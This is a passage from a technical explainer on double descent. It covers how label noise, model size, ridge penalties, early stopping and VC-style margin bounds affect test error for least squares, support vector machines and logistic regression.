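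On clean data with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the test error was lowest at 20 features, peaked at 50 and then fell to a nearly constant level above that minimum. Contaminated labels removed the first descent, so the error rose from 5 features to the peak at 50, whatever the ratio, and then kept falling up to 5,000 features. Contaminated features made little difference to the curve.

Werner found that with 5,000 features, the minimum-norm solution fitted to noisy labels had error comparable to that of a model of the same size trained on clean data, and described the solution as surprisingly robust. Standard robust methods, which give outlying labels less influence, did worse at that size.

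This looks less impressive under the exact Gaussian formula. The next table applies the formula to Werner's design with independent features, normally distributed true weights (an average r² of 20) and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The risks in the table come from the formula, not from Werner's measurements.

| Features p | Clean labels | 10% contaminated | 50% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 692 | 3,451 |
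| 40 | 18 | 4,462 | 22,240 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,034 | 5,116 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 30 | 70 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 20. At 5,000 features, 50 examples span only 1% of the dimensions, so the minimum-norm solution misses 99% of the signal even when the labels are clean. It withstands contamination because it has learned almost nothing. With half the labels contaminated, its risk is 70, which is far below the thousands near the peak but still more than three times the zero model's risk. Werner may well be right that this solution beats the robust methods at large p, but in this setting that is a poor reason to use a very large model.

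The formula also explains some of the variations that Werner tried. With 200 training examples instead of 50, the error at the largest sizes was higher and still falling, as expected with γ at about 20 instead of 100. Adding 10,000 to the labels instead of 100 gave curves of the same shape but with much larger errors. In the formula, the variance grows with the square of the contamination, so making the contamination 100 times larger multiplies the variance by 10,000.

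The result depended on the features having mean zero. When Werner gave them a mean of 5, the error of models trained on contaminated labels no longer fell below its small-model level after the peak. This is probably because the contamination always raises the labels. Features with a common positive mean let the model fit this average shift with very small weights, and the shift then carries over to every new prediction.

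One of the robust methods used the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors. Its peak was much lower than that of least squares even on clean data, where there were no outliers to resist. Werner suggests that this is because the Huber model was fitted by gradient descent, which the near-singular matrix at p = n affects less than it affects the exact least-squares solution. Gradient descent fits the directions with small singular values last, and near p = n it reached its limit of 100 steps, probably before it had fitted them.

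Flipped class labels are a much milder problem than Werner's outliers. A flip changes a label by 2, so flipping 10% of the labels adds an average squared error of 0.4 to labels with a variance of 1. Adding 100 to 10% of the labels adds an average squared error of 1,000 to a signal with a variance of 20. This difference may be why least squares still showed a first descent on the noisy digits but not in Werner's simulation.

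## Why does label noise move the peak for support vector machines?

Wrong labels make the two classes harder to separate with a flat boundary, so the SVM's interpolation threshold changes with the amount of noise, while the least squares threshold stays at p = n.

A linear classifier can separate some sets of points whose labels least squares cannot fit exactly. In a plane, the classifier has three adjustable numbers, w₁, w₂ and b, so least squares can reproduce any labels on three points but usually not on four. Yet if no three of the four points lie on a line, a straight line can separate them under 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

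### Purely random labels

In 1965, Thomas Cover derived a general formula for the chance that a flat boundary through the origin can separate randomly labeled points. For n points with p features and no special alignments, each labeled by a fair coin toss, this chance equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 further tosses. It is exactly one half when p = n/2.

The change from inseparable to separable is abrupt. With 800 points, the chance that the data are separable is about 2% at 372 features, 50% at 400 and 98% at 428. An SVM can therefore memorise 800 random labels with little more than 400 features, about half as many as least squares needs.

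### Partly wrong labels

Real labels fall between perfect and random. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derived the threshold for independent, normally distributed features in the limit of large n and p. It is the ratio γ* that solves g(γ) = γ, where

g(γ) = min over t of E[(H + tV)₋²].

The subscript minus sign means that positive values become zero. V is the product GY, where Y is the label and G is a standard normal variable representing the example's score along the true direction, as far as the model's features capture it. V is positive when that direction puts the example on its labelled side. The number t sets how much weight the classifier gives to the true direction relative to the others. H, another standard normal variable, represents a random score from those other directions.

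If H + tV is negative, the example falls on the wrong side, and g is the average squared shortfall at the t that minimizes it. Roughly, each feature can make up one unit of the total squared shortfall, so the classes become separable once p exceeds n times g. With coin-toss labels, the true direction doesn't help, so the best t is zero and g is 1/2, which agrees with Cover's result. With clean labels and all the useful features in the model, V is always positive, so a large t brings g down to zero.

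Deng and colleagues proved the result for two kinds of labels, those from a logistic model and those from two overlapping bell-shaped classes. Labels enter the formula only through V, so it should also apply to the earlier worked example, in which the label is the sign of x·β, flipped with probability ρ. V is then |G| with probability 1 − ρ and −|G| with probability ρ. Minimising over t gives

γ* = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)φ/π,

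where φ is the angle between 0 and π/2 that satisfies tan φ − φ = πρ/(1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 10%, the right-hand side is 0.393 and φ is 0.920 radians, or about 53 degrees. The threshold ratio is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.293 = 0.334, which is 267 features for 800 examples.

At the threshold, φ is also the angle between the SVM's boundary and the true boundary, so the clean test error is φ/π. The next table compares this error with that of least squares using the same number of features. The values come from this calculation and the earlier least-squares formula, not from published experiments.

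| Flip rate ρ | Threshold ratio γ* | Features at n = 800 | SVM clean error at γ* | Least-squares clean error at γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.149 | 119 | 14.2% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0.262 | 210 | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 0.334 | 267 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 0.418 | 335 | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 400 | 50% | 50% |

The first few wrong labels move the threshold the most. When the fraction of wrong labels ρ is small, the ratio of features to training examples at the threshold is close to the cube root of 3ρ/π², so eight wrong labels among 800 raise the threshold from zero to 119 features. Increasing the noise from 20% to 50% adds only 65 features.

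### The digit experiment again

Label noise raises the threshold both in this model and in Lee and Cherkassky's SVM experiment, but the sizes of the increases should not be compared. With clean labels, the threshold was near 100 features in their digit experiment but is zero in the worked example. The example assumes that even the smallest model contains every useful feature, whereas 100 random ReLU features can only approximate the boundary between 5s and 8s. In Deng and colleagues' formula, useful features missing from the model make the labels less predictable, much as flipped labels do. A small effect of this kind would be enough to explain the threshold for clean digits, since flipping 0.6% of the labels, or about five in 800 images, raises the threshold in the worked example to 100.

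Cover's count also suggests a tighter upper limit on the SVM's threshold for the digits. The limit from least squares was about 800 features, but even random labels become separable near 400. The thresholds with noisy labels therefore probably lie between 100 and 400 features, unless the soft margin raises them.

Lee and Cherkassky explain the shift through support vectors, the training examples that alone determine the SVM's decision boundary. In a hard-margin SVM, these are the examples with yf(x) exactly 1. On clean digits, training error reached zero where the number of features equalled the number of support vectors. Lee and Cherkassky argue that noisy data need more support vectors, and hence more features to reach zero training error.

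The worked example is consistent with them. The share of examples that are support vectors at the threshold is exactly γ*. At ρ = 10%, 29% of the correctly labelled examples and 71% of the wrongly labelled ones are support vectors. About 210 of the 267 support vectors have correct labels, so most of the added features are needed to keep correctly labelled examples on the right side of the boundary while it fits the flipped labels. The equal numbers of features and support vectors don't explain the threshold by themselves, because an SVM with p weights normally has at most p support vectors and reaches that limit at the threshold. The number of features it needs depends on how well a flat boundary can fit the labels.

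### How the loss function changes the peak

Much of the theory concerns the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), rather than the SVM. Once the classes are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The logistic and hard-margin SVM error curves are therefore the same beyond the separability threshold.

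Kini and Thrampoulidis compared this curve with the least-squares curve. The logistic peak was at the separability threshold, where p/n was less than half its value at the least-squares peak. The logistic error also changed much less around its peak. Beyond p = n, the logistic loss gave lower error in all their plots, but when each method used its best model size, least squares sometimes did better. This happened when the first features held most of the useful information, so a small model was enough.

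As with least squares, the SVM's weights grow without limit as the model approaches its threshold from above. But the part of the SVM's weights along β grows in proportion to the noise part, so the boundary keeps its angle φ to the true one instead of ending up in a random direction. At ρ = 10%, this gives the SVM an error of 29% at its threshold, compared with 50% for least squares at p = n. At the SVM's threshold, however, least squares has an error of only 22.5% because its own threshold is still far away.

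In this example, the SVM's error rises after the threshold, from 29% at 267 features to about 34% at 800 and 37% at 1,600. This agrees with the early theoretical work that found no peak for the perceptron of optimal stability. For the SVM to have a second descent, larger models must add useful features, and here every added feature is irrelevant to the label. Deng and colleagues let larger models include more of the true features, and their error curves fall again past the threshold. More random ReLU features also approximate the true boundary better, which is probably why the noisy digits showed a peak.

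*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) compares least squares and logistic regression on random features, with clean labels, three training examples per input dimension and a very small ridge penalty (λ = 10⁻⁴). Least squares peaked where the number of features p equalled the number of examples n. Logistic regression peaked earlier, where the data became separable, and had the lower error except in a small region around its own peak. With the penalty tuned and the number of features going to infinity, the gap was small, about 16% error against 17%. The logistic threshold was near Cover's n/2 when the inputs had many more dimensions than there were examples. It fell as the number of examples per dimension increased, which Gerace and colleagues attribute to correlations that make the data easier to separate.

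The closest theoretical parallel to the noisy digits is in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems* (d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues, 2021), which also used random features but flipped some of the labels. It compared least squares with logistic regression, using the same small penalty of 10⁻³ for both. Least squares had a peak with or without label noise. Logistic regression had one only when the labels were noisy, and it was much smaller than the least-squares peak. Lee and Cherkassky saw the same pattern with the SVM, so their result is less likely to be an accident of one set of images.

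The two theoretical papers differ on whether logistic regression has a peak on clean labels. D'Ascoli and colleagues used a penalty ten times as large and a third as many examples per input dimension, and either difference could explain this. The same penalty also affects the two losses unequally. On separable data, the logistic loss has no finite solution without a penalty, so even a small one changes the result a great deal. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of how the two methods behave with light regularisation than of how the losses behave alone.

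### Where the two methods become the same

As the number of features grows past the threshold, more training examples become support vectors. If all of them do, then yf(x) = 1 for every example, and since y is −1 or +1, f(x) = y, just as in least squares. The SVM solution has the smallest norm of all weights that satisfy yf(x) ≥ 1 on every training example, and these include every exact fit. So if the SVM solution fits the labels exactly, it is also the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

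Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, with enough features, every training point becomes a support vector with high probability. In one of their examples, with 32 training points, 16,384 Fourier features and 10% label noise, all 32 points became support vectors as long as the high-frequency features were not scaled down too steeply.

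For independent normal features of equal variance, the theorem in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* guarantees the match with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

p > 10n ln n + n − 1.

With 800 examples, this is about 54,300 features. The guarantee covers any fixed labels that do not depend on the features. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) extended the result to labels that depend on the features, with or without noise.

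The true requirement is lower. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* that the change happens around p = 2n ln n, or about 10,700 features for 800 examples. They saw the same transition in simulations with many other feature distributions. The required ratio γ increases slowly with n, from 13 at 800 examples to 28 at a million, so at any fixed ratio the two methods don't match exactly in the limit of large n.

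A leave-one-out test from these two papers explains where 2n ln n comes from. The test fits minimum-norm least squares to all examples but one, then computes the score f(x) of the left-out example, whose label is y. Every example is a support vector, and the SVM therefore matches least squares, exactly when yf(x) is below 1 for each example left out in turn. If the labels are unrelated to the features, these n values of yf(x) are roughly normal with variance n/p. The largest is close to √(2n ln n / p), which is below 1 when p exceeds 2n ln n.

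Mislabelled examples pass this test easily. If the other examples predict anything useful, they tend to push a mislabelled example towards its true side, which makes yf(x) negative. Correctly labelled examples make the two methods' solutions differ, because the SVM can leave yf(x) above 1 for them, while least squares has to bring it back to 1.

Once the SVM and least squares match, the SVM's margin gives no extra protection against noise. The SVM gives mislabeled examples scores of exactly −1 or +1, just as it does correctly labeled ones, and the least-squares formulas for bias and variance apply to it unchanged. The two methods have already converged much of the way well before they match exactly. In the worked example, at p = 2n and ρ = 10%, the error is about 37% for the SVM and 38% for least squares. For clean, separable data, Hsu and colleagues quote an estimate by Buhot and Gordon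 that about 97% of examples are support vectors at p = 5n and 99.8% at p = 10n.

Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, studied classes that form two bell-shaped clouds, centred at η and −η. For clean labels, their guarantee that the methods coincide needs p to exceed both 10n ln n + n − 1 and a constant times n√(ln 2n)‖η‖. With flipped labels, p must also exceed a constant times n‖η‖², which is a stricter condition when the classes are far apart. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't show that noise stops the methods from coinciding. The simulations on clean data suggest the opposite, since they produced more support vectors when the classes were harder to tell apart. Mislabelled examples pass the leave-one-out test easily, so the extra condition may well come from the method of proof.

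For real images, the number of features can be a misleading guide to whether the SVM matches least squares. When features differ in variance, the condition of Hsu and colleagues requires, among other things, that the sum of the variances in all directions be large compared with n ln n times the largest variance. With random features of a fixed set of images, this ratio levels off as p grows, because the features approach a fixed kernel. The SVM and least squares may therefore never match exactly on the digits.

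### How a soft margin blurs the threshold

These thresholds are for the hard-margin SVM. Lee and Cherkassky used a soft-margin SVM, which gives a different solution only when some hard-margin coefficient αᵢ exceeds C. This happens just above the threshold, where the weights are very large. The largest coefficients tend to belong to wrongly labelled examples deep inside the other class, so the soft-margin SVM leaves these unfitted first.

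In the worked example with ρ = 10% and 800 training examples, C = 64 changes the solution only within roughly ten features above the threshold, and C = 1 changes it within roughly 70. The range may be wider for image features, which are strongly correlated and can need larger weights to separate the same labels. A threshold measured where training error first reaches zero can then lie somewhat above the point where the classes become separable.

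The support vectors of a soft-margin SVM include the examples that violate the margin as well as those exactly on it, as Hsu and colleagues note. Below the threshold, a noisy dataset can therefore have many more support vectors than features. The number of support vectors should equal the number of features only near the point where the last violations disappear, which is where Lee and Cherkassky found them equal on clean digits.

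## When does a small model beat a very large one on noisy data?

On noisy data, a small model usually beats a very large interpolating one when a few features capture most of the signal. The very large model can win if its extra features add enough signal to outweigh the harm from fitting wrong labels. The small model did better on Lee and Cherkassky's noisy digits and on Nikolaou's noisy artificial task. Neither comparison used a penalty tuned for each model size, and such tuning can change which model wins.

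### What the extra features have to add

Suppose 80 features contain all of the signal and there are 800 training examples. By the isotropic formula, least squares on those 80 features has a risk of 0.11σ². Adding features unrelated to the label takes the model past the peak and into the second descent, where Hastie and colleagues put the lowest risk at a feature-to-example ratio of γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). At an SNR of 5, this is about 1,450 features, and the risk is 3.5σ², about thirty times the small model's risk.

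Useless features do help when the small model is already close to the peak in risk. If the signal needed 760 features instead of 80, the risk would be 19σ² without the extra features and the same 3.5σ² with them. The extra features lower the risk because they spread out the weights, much as a ridge penalty would. The two risks are equal at about 620 useful features. Below that, a model in the second descent can beat the small one only if the added features carry signal that the small model lacks, as extra random ReLU features can.

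### When the missing signal shrinks with size

Hastie and colleagues express this by assuming that a model with p = γn features misses a share u = (1 + γ)^(−a) of the signal. (The exponent a is unrelated to the slope a in the earlier classification example.) With no features, the model misses the whole signal. At γ = 1, it misses half of the signal if a = 1 but only 3% if a = 5, so a large a means that the first features capture most of the signal.

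Since the features are independent, the missing signal acts like additional label noise. The risk is then

R = (r²u + σ²γ)/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + r²u(1/γ + 1/(γ − 1)) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the interpolation threshold, a model can beat the zero model only if a > 1 + 1/SNR. Otherwise, even the first few features add variance faster than they add signal.

Above the threshold, an interpolating model can recover at most r²/γ of the signal, while label noise adds σ²/(γ − 1) to its risk. At an SNR of 1 or less, the noise term is always larger, so every interpolating model does worse than the zero model, whatever the value of a. At an SNR above 1, for every a, some interpolating model beats the zero model. The overall minimum risk therefore lies past the threshold whenever the SNR is above 1 and a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the next table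 shows. The table's values come from the formula with r² = 5, so the zero model has a risk of 5.

| a | SNR | Lowest risk below the threshold | Lowest risk above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.00 (no features) | 4.62 (γ = 5.3) |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.13 (γ = 0.29) | 3.90 (γ = 2.4) |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4.58 (γ = 0.18) | 4.64 (γ = 4.1) |
| 2.5 | 1 | 4.92 (γ = 0.07) | always above 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.22 (γ = 0.41) | 3.52 (γ = 1.9) |

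With 800 examples and a = 1, the best model has about 4,200 features, but its risk is only 8% below that of the zero model. It does best mainly because small models learn nothing useful here. With a = 5, a model with about 330 features is enough to capture most of the signal, and the best interpolating model has a 59% higher risk.

At a = 2.5, the large model beats the small one at an SNR of 5 but narrowly loses to it at an SNR of 2. The features and signal are the same in both cases, so noise alone reverses the order.

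These results are for squared error, which can be high for large models that still classify fairly well. Label noise can also reverse which model has the lower classification error. With missing features added to the earlier classification example at an exponent of 1.5, the best error with clean labels is 38.1% below the threshold and 37.7% above it. At ρ = 10%, the small model is better, with an error of 40.4% against 40.8%, and at ρ = 20% it has 42.7% against 43.4%. The gaps are small because every model in this example is poor, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

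### Model sizes at high and low noise

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) compared small and very large models built on random ReLU features. They generated each numerical label by passing 15 inputs through a fixed "teacher" network with 30 hidden units and adding noise. They fitted the labels of 300 training examples by gradient descent on squared error, using between 1 and 16,326 random features, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

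At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1, a model with about 60 features had the lowest test error after long training. Small models also did better than large ones at an SNR of 0.01, where the labels were almost pure noise. At an SNR of 10, the largest model did best, with 16,326 features, or 54 times the number of examples.

Advani and colleagues explain this by splitting the error of a fully trained model into three parts. Approximation error remains even with the best possible weights. Null-space error comes from directions in feature space that the training examples do not cover, and overfitting error comes from the peculiarities of a finite sample. Extra features reduce the approximation error, which helps a lot when the labels are clean. Noisy labels add an error that no model can remove, so this reduction matters less. They also increase the overfitting error, which was higher for the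 larger model in a comparison of 10 and 200 features with 50 examples.

Advani and colleagues also trained networks to tell 7s from 9s, using 1,024 MNIST images with no added label noise. The largest models did best. Lee and Cherkassky's task of telling 5s from 8s is similar in kind and size, so this result fits the idea that wrong labels made their large models do worse than smaller ones. However, Advani and colleagues stopped training early to save computing time, which may also have helped the large models.

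### The final ascent

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that enough label noise can make the test loss rise again after the second descent. They call this the "final ascent" and attribute it to variance. The isotropic formula also has a rise at large γ, but that rise comes from bias, because the model recovers less of the signal as γ grows.

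In the theoretical model, the label is a linear function of d inputs plus noise of variance σ². The p features are random linear combinations of the inputs, and ridge regression uses the same penalty λ at every width p. The number of examples n grows much faster than d, while the ratio q = σ²d/n stays fixed. As p grows, the bias falls, and the variance that would exist even with clean labels rises and then falls. The variance due to label noise is proportional to q and only rises with p. When q is large enough, this noise variance outweighs the other two terms at large widths.

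Their formula for this variance is long, but the reason for the rise is fairly simple. In each direction of the input space, ridge regression recovers some share t of the signal and lets in noise to the same extent. That direction then contributes

(1 − t)² + qt²

to the risk, up to a constant factor. The contribution is lowest at t = 1/(1 + q), which is less than 1 if there is any noise. In a wide model, t is roughly (p/d)/(p/d + λ₀), where λ₀ = λd/n. Widening the model therefore pushes t past its best value and towards 1, and the risk rises towards q.

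With λ₀ = 1 and q = 0.64, for example, the risk is 0.58 at p = d, 0.43 at p = 3d, 0.53 at p = 10d and 0.63 at p = 100d. With clean labels, the risk keeps falling as p grows, from 0.45 at p = d to almost zero.

The final ascent in this model thus occurs because adding features weakens the effect of a fixed λ. With more features, the model can produce the same scores with smaller weights, which incur a smaller penalty. The simulations of Xue and colleagues with d = 100 support this. At 10,000 features, the variance due to label noise was 1.0σ² with 200 examples and 0.33σ² with 400, for both λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2. Ordinary least squares on the 100 raw inputs, with no penalty, gives the same values.

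This also explains why a stronger penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced, a result Xue and colleagues call surprising. The stronger penalty lowers the error of medium-sized models but hardly affects the widest ones. More data makes the ascent less pronounced because it reduces q.

The same dependence on the amount of data appeared in two-layer networks trained on MNIST with λ = 0.001 and 60% of the labels shuffled (ρ of about 54%). Networks trained on a twentieth of the images (about 3,000) showed the final ascent, but those trained on half of the images did not. Across all the image experiments, which included much larger networks, the ascent appeared with as few as 20% of the labels shuffled (ρ of about 18%). Two training methods designed to resist wrong labels, ELR and DivideMix, did not remove the ascent, and ELR sometimes made it more pronounced.

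The networks are weaker evidence for the explanation than the simulations. They learn their features during training, so the effect of a fixed penalty may not weaken in the same way. The curves also show test loss, which can rise without a matching rise in classification errors.

### Tuning the penalty for each model size

If a fixed penalty becomes less effective as the model grows, we can choose a new one for each size. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this works in a simple case, where the inputs are independent normal variables and the model is trained on a random projection of them onto fewer dimensions. With the best ridge penalty at each size, the expected test error never increases as the model grows. The result holds for any number of examples, any noise level and any true weights.

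When the model uses all p features, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², or p/SNR. With 800 features, it is 160 at an SNR of 5 and 800 at an SNR of 1. The best penalty grows in proportion to the noise variance σ² and does not depend on the number of training examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues also fitted random ReLU features to 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes. Models with too little regularisation had the usual peak, and tuning the penalty removed it. They added no label noise, but the theorem covers noise. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem to more realistic features in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. They showed that with a tuned penalty, more random features always lower the expected squared error, whatever the task. Their derivation treats the features as Gaussian, an assumption they checked against experiments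 on real data.

These theorems are compatible with the final ascent, since Xue and colleagues kept λ fixed. The ascent is harder to reconcile with *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019), which also held a penalty fixed yet repeatedly found the lowest error at very large widths, even with noisy labels. The results probably differ because Mei and Montanari multiply λ by the number of features, so their "fixed" penalty grows with the model and keeps its effect. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, they found that the best very wide model needs almost no penalty and interpolates. Below it, the best model is still very wide but needs a positive penalty, so it no longer fits every wrong label.

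Tuning does not make larger models better in every setting. In the model with missing share (1 + γ)^(−a), Hastie and colleagues found that tuned ridge regression does best near γ = 1 and gets worse beyond it. For a = 2.5 and an SNR of 5, their formula gives a risk of 2.86 at γ = 0.85, 3.37 at γ = 2 and 4.21 at γ = 5. Without a penalty, models on the two sides of the threshold reach 3.90 and 4.13. The tuned model at γ = 0.85 does far better than both, but the very large tuned model at γ = 5 does worse than both.

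This case differs from the theorems in the order of the features. Here the useful features come first, and the penalty shrinks their weights as much as those of the nearly useless ones that follow. Random features all come from the same distribution, so the thousandth is on average as useful as the tenth. Lee and Cherkassky used random features on their digits, so the theorem suggests that with a tuned penalty, their largest least-squares models would have matched or beaten the small ones in squared error, even with noisy labels.

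Hastie and colleagues also describe a setting in which very large models perform best without an explicit ridge penalty. The label depends on a few hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, and the remaining noise acts like a built-in ridge penalty. In their example, the best explicit penalty was close to zero at large γ, but the variance of the label noise was only one hundredth of the signal's.

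### Stopping early

Gradient descent can limit overfitting without a penalty term if it stops before fitting the directions with small singular values, which magnify label noise the most.

With 300 examples and an SNR of 1, Advani and colleagues found the lowest error at about 60 features after long training, but at 16,326 features when they stopped each model early, at its best point. For linear models at an SNR of 5, the error with early stopping was within 3% of that of optimally tuned ridge regression, which no other method can beat in their Gaussian setting. This gap was widest near the threshold.

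Early stopping works only if training starts from small weights. A model with more features than examples has weight directions orthogonal to every training example, and gradient descent never changes the weights along them. Large random starting weights therefore cause error that remains no matter when training stops.

Practitioners don't know the best penalty or stopping time in advance, but they can estimate it without clean labels. Symmetric flips don't change how classifiers rank by error rate, so a large enough validation set with noisy labels can be used to find the best one. For ridge regression on isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each training example after fitting it to all the others, does as well as using the optimal penalty in the limit of large n and p.

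## Does the size of the weights explain the damage?

Ridge penalties and early stopping keep the weight norm small and reduce the harm from wrong labels. Lee and Cherkassky use the norm to explain the whole double descent curve, including the effect of label noise. Their account works fairly well near the peak, where wrong labels increase the norm. But far past the interpolation threshold, label noise can do real damage while hardly changing the norm, and in kernel classifiers it can multiply the norm by ten and do almost no damage.

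### The VC account

Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory measures the capacity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on p features, h is p + 1, or 3 for straight lines in a plane. With high probability, the test error exceeds the training error by at most an amount that grows with h/n.

If h simply counted features, this would give no useful limit for a model with more features than examples. Lee and Cherkassky therefore use a version for classifiers that separate the classes with a gap. If all the training examples lie within a ball of radius 1 in feature space, then

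h ≤ min(‖w‖², p) + 1.

Short weights mean a wide gap, and a ball of radius 1 has room for only a few points that wide gaps can split in every possible way. For a model with no training mistakes, their bound on the test error is

(3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1).

Below the threshold, h grows with p while the training error falls, and the best small model balances these two effects. Past the threshold, the training error stays at zero and extra features reduce the norm of the weights, so both h and the bound fall. Fitting wrong labels requires a larger norm, so noise raises the bound throughout the second descent. In a small model, p caps h whatever the labels are, so noise can raise the bound only by raising the training error. This would explain why the small models did better on the noisy digits. The explanation applies to both least squares and the SVM because the formula uses only the training error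 and the norm.

For the least-squares classifier with 2,000 features, n = 800 and a squared norm of 3.3 give a bound of 8.0%, or 10.0% with the extra 1 in h included. The measured error is 3.7%, so the bound is close for one of this kind.

Lee and Cherkassky argue that other researchers dismissed VC theory because they used bounds that shrink like √(h/n) instead of h/n. At h/n = 0.1, Lee and Cherkassky put the excess error at about 10% with the h/n bound and 33% with the √(h/n) bound. These figures leave out the factor of 3 and the logarithm, which raise the h/n bound to 99%. For 800 examples, that full bound drops below 50% only when h is about 31 or less.

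### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Structural risk minimisation, the model-selection method of VC theory, arranges classifiers in nested classes of growing capacity and picks the class with the lowest bound on test error. Lee and Cherkassky describe doing this either by adding features until the training error is low enough or by holding the training error at zero and looking for the smallest norm. A plot of test error against p switches from the first method to the second at the threshold, so they prefer to analyse the two descents separately.

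In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reach a similar conclusion without VC theory. They repeated the MNIST experiment with 10,000 images. They show that, past the threshold, minimum-norm least squares is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines the p features into n new ones, using the singular vectors of the feature matrix and ignoring the labels. The second fits the labels exactly with those n features. The number of fitted dimensions therefore stops growing at n, and further raw features only improve the combinations.

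Curth and colleagues found that the error followed the classic U-shaped curve when they varied only the number of fitted combinations, but only fell when they varied the number of excess features alone. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from adding combinations to adding excess features at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 combinations instead of 10,000. A second descent appeared even in models that never interpolated, a case that Lee and Cherkassky's zero-training-error formula does not cover.

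Curth and colleagues then replaced p with an effective number of parameters. A least-squares prediction is a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the new input. Their measure is n times the sum of the squared coefficients, averaged over the test inputs. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

Unlike the weight norm, the effective number of parameters of a least-squares model does not change when labels are flipped, because it is computed from coefficients that depend only on the inputs. With isotropic features and 800 examples, it is about 8,000 at γ = 1.1 and 89 at γ = 10. Noise adds σ²/n to the risk for each effective parameter. In Lee and Cherkassky's account, by contrast, noise raises the complexity itself.

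### How much of it is a theorem?

The factor of 3 is an empirical choice and doesn't come from VC theory. The general formula has a constant a₁ in front and another, a₂, that multiplies n inside the logarithm. Only the worst-case values, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2, cover every distribution. Lee and Cherkassky recommend a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1 because these values matched measured curves on several datasets. The full formula also includes a term for the probability that the bound fails. They set this probability to 4/√n, which is 14% for 800 examples.

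With that term and h = 4.3, the limit for the 2,000-feature classifier is 16.5% with the worst-case constants and 11.3% with the recommended ones. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, which they found more accurate for clean data, it is 3.8%, almost exactly the measured error. But when they added 5% label noise, the measured error exceeded the limit given by these constants, so that limit is a fitted curve rather than a bound. The constants mostly set the height of the curve, while the peak and the fall after it come from ‖w‖². One pair of constants followed the digit curves at several noise levels, which supports the explanation based on weight size.

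The condition about the ball is more of a problem. Lee and Cherkassky rescaled their features to meet it, but a range of −1 to 1 limits each coordinate, not the length of the whole vector. An example with 2,000 features can be as long as √2000, or about 45. For a ball of radius R, the squared norm in the formula becomes R²‖w‖². Even if R² were only 200, h could be as high as 661 and the bound would be far above 100%.

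The norm of 3.3 is a sign that the examples extend outside the unit ball. The classifier's scores for the training 5s and 8s differ by 2, so each 5 must be at least 2/√3.3 = 1.1 away from each 8. The unit ball is only 2 across, and some handwritten 5s look a lot like 8s, so this much separation seems unlikely inside it.

The VC bound also requires the class to be chosen before anyone sees the data, but Lee and Cherkassky compute h from the trained weights. Structural risk minimisation solves this by listing the classes in advance, with ‖w‖² at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, and dividing the allowed failure probability among them. If class k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), the bound for a model in class 4 rises by only (3/800) ln 20, or 1.1 percentage points.

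A limit on the norm does not by itself limit which labelings a linear classifier can produce. Halving the weights and the offset leaves every predicted class unchanged, so linear classifiers with small weights can still label p + 1 points in every way. In this strict sense, the review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* is right to treat VC dimension as a measure of nominal capacity, which stays high even when training reaches only a small part of the class. The norm matters only together with the requirement yf(x) ≥ 1, and whether a classifier meets that requirement depends on where the training examples lie. The plain VC bound does not cover the resulting sets of classifiers because they depend on the data.

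Later theorems do. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace them to work by Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999. Their own theorem holds for every weight vector and every margin at once, so it remains valid for a margin measured after training. If yf(x) ≥ 1 for all training examples, the examples lie within a unit ball, and ‖w‖² is at most n, the test error is at most a constant times

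(‖w‖²/n)(ln(n/‖w‖²) + 1),

plus a small term for the probability of failure. This is Lee and Cherkassky's formula with h = ‖w‖², except that the theorem does not specify the constant. So the shape of their bound has a proof behind it, but the number 3 does not.

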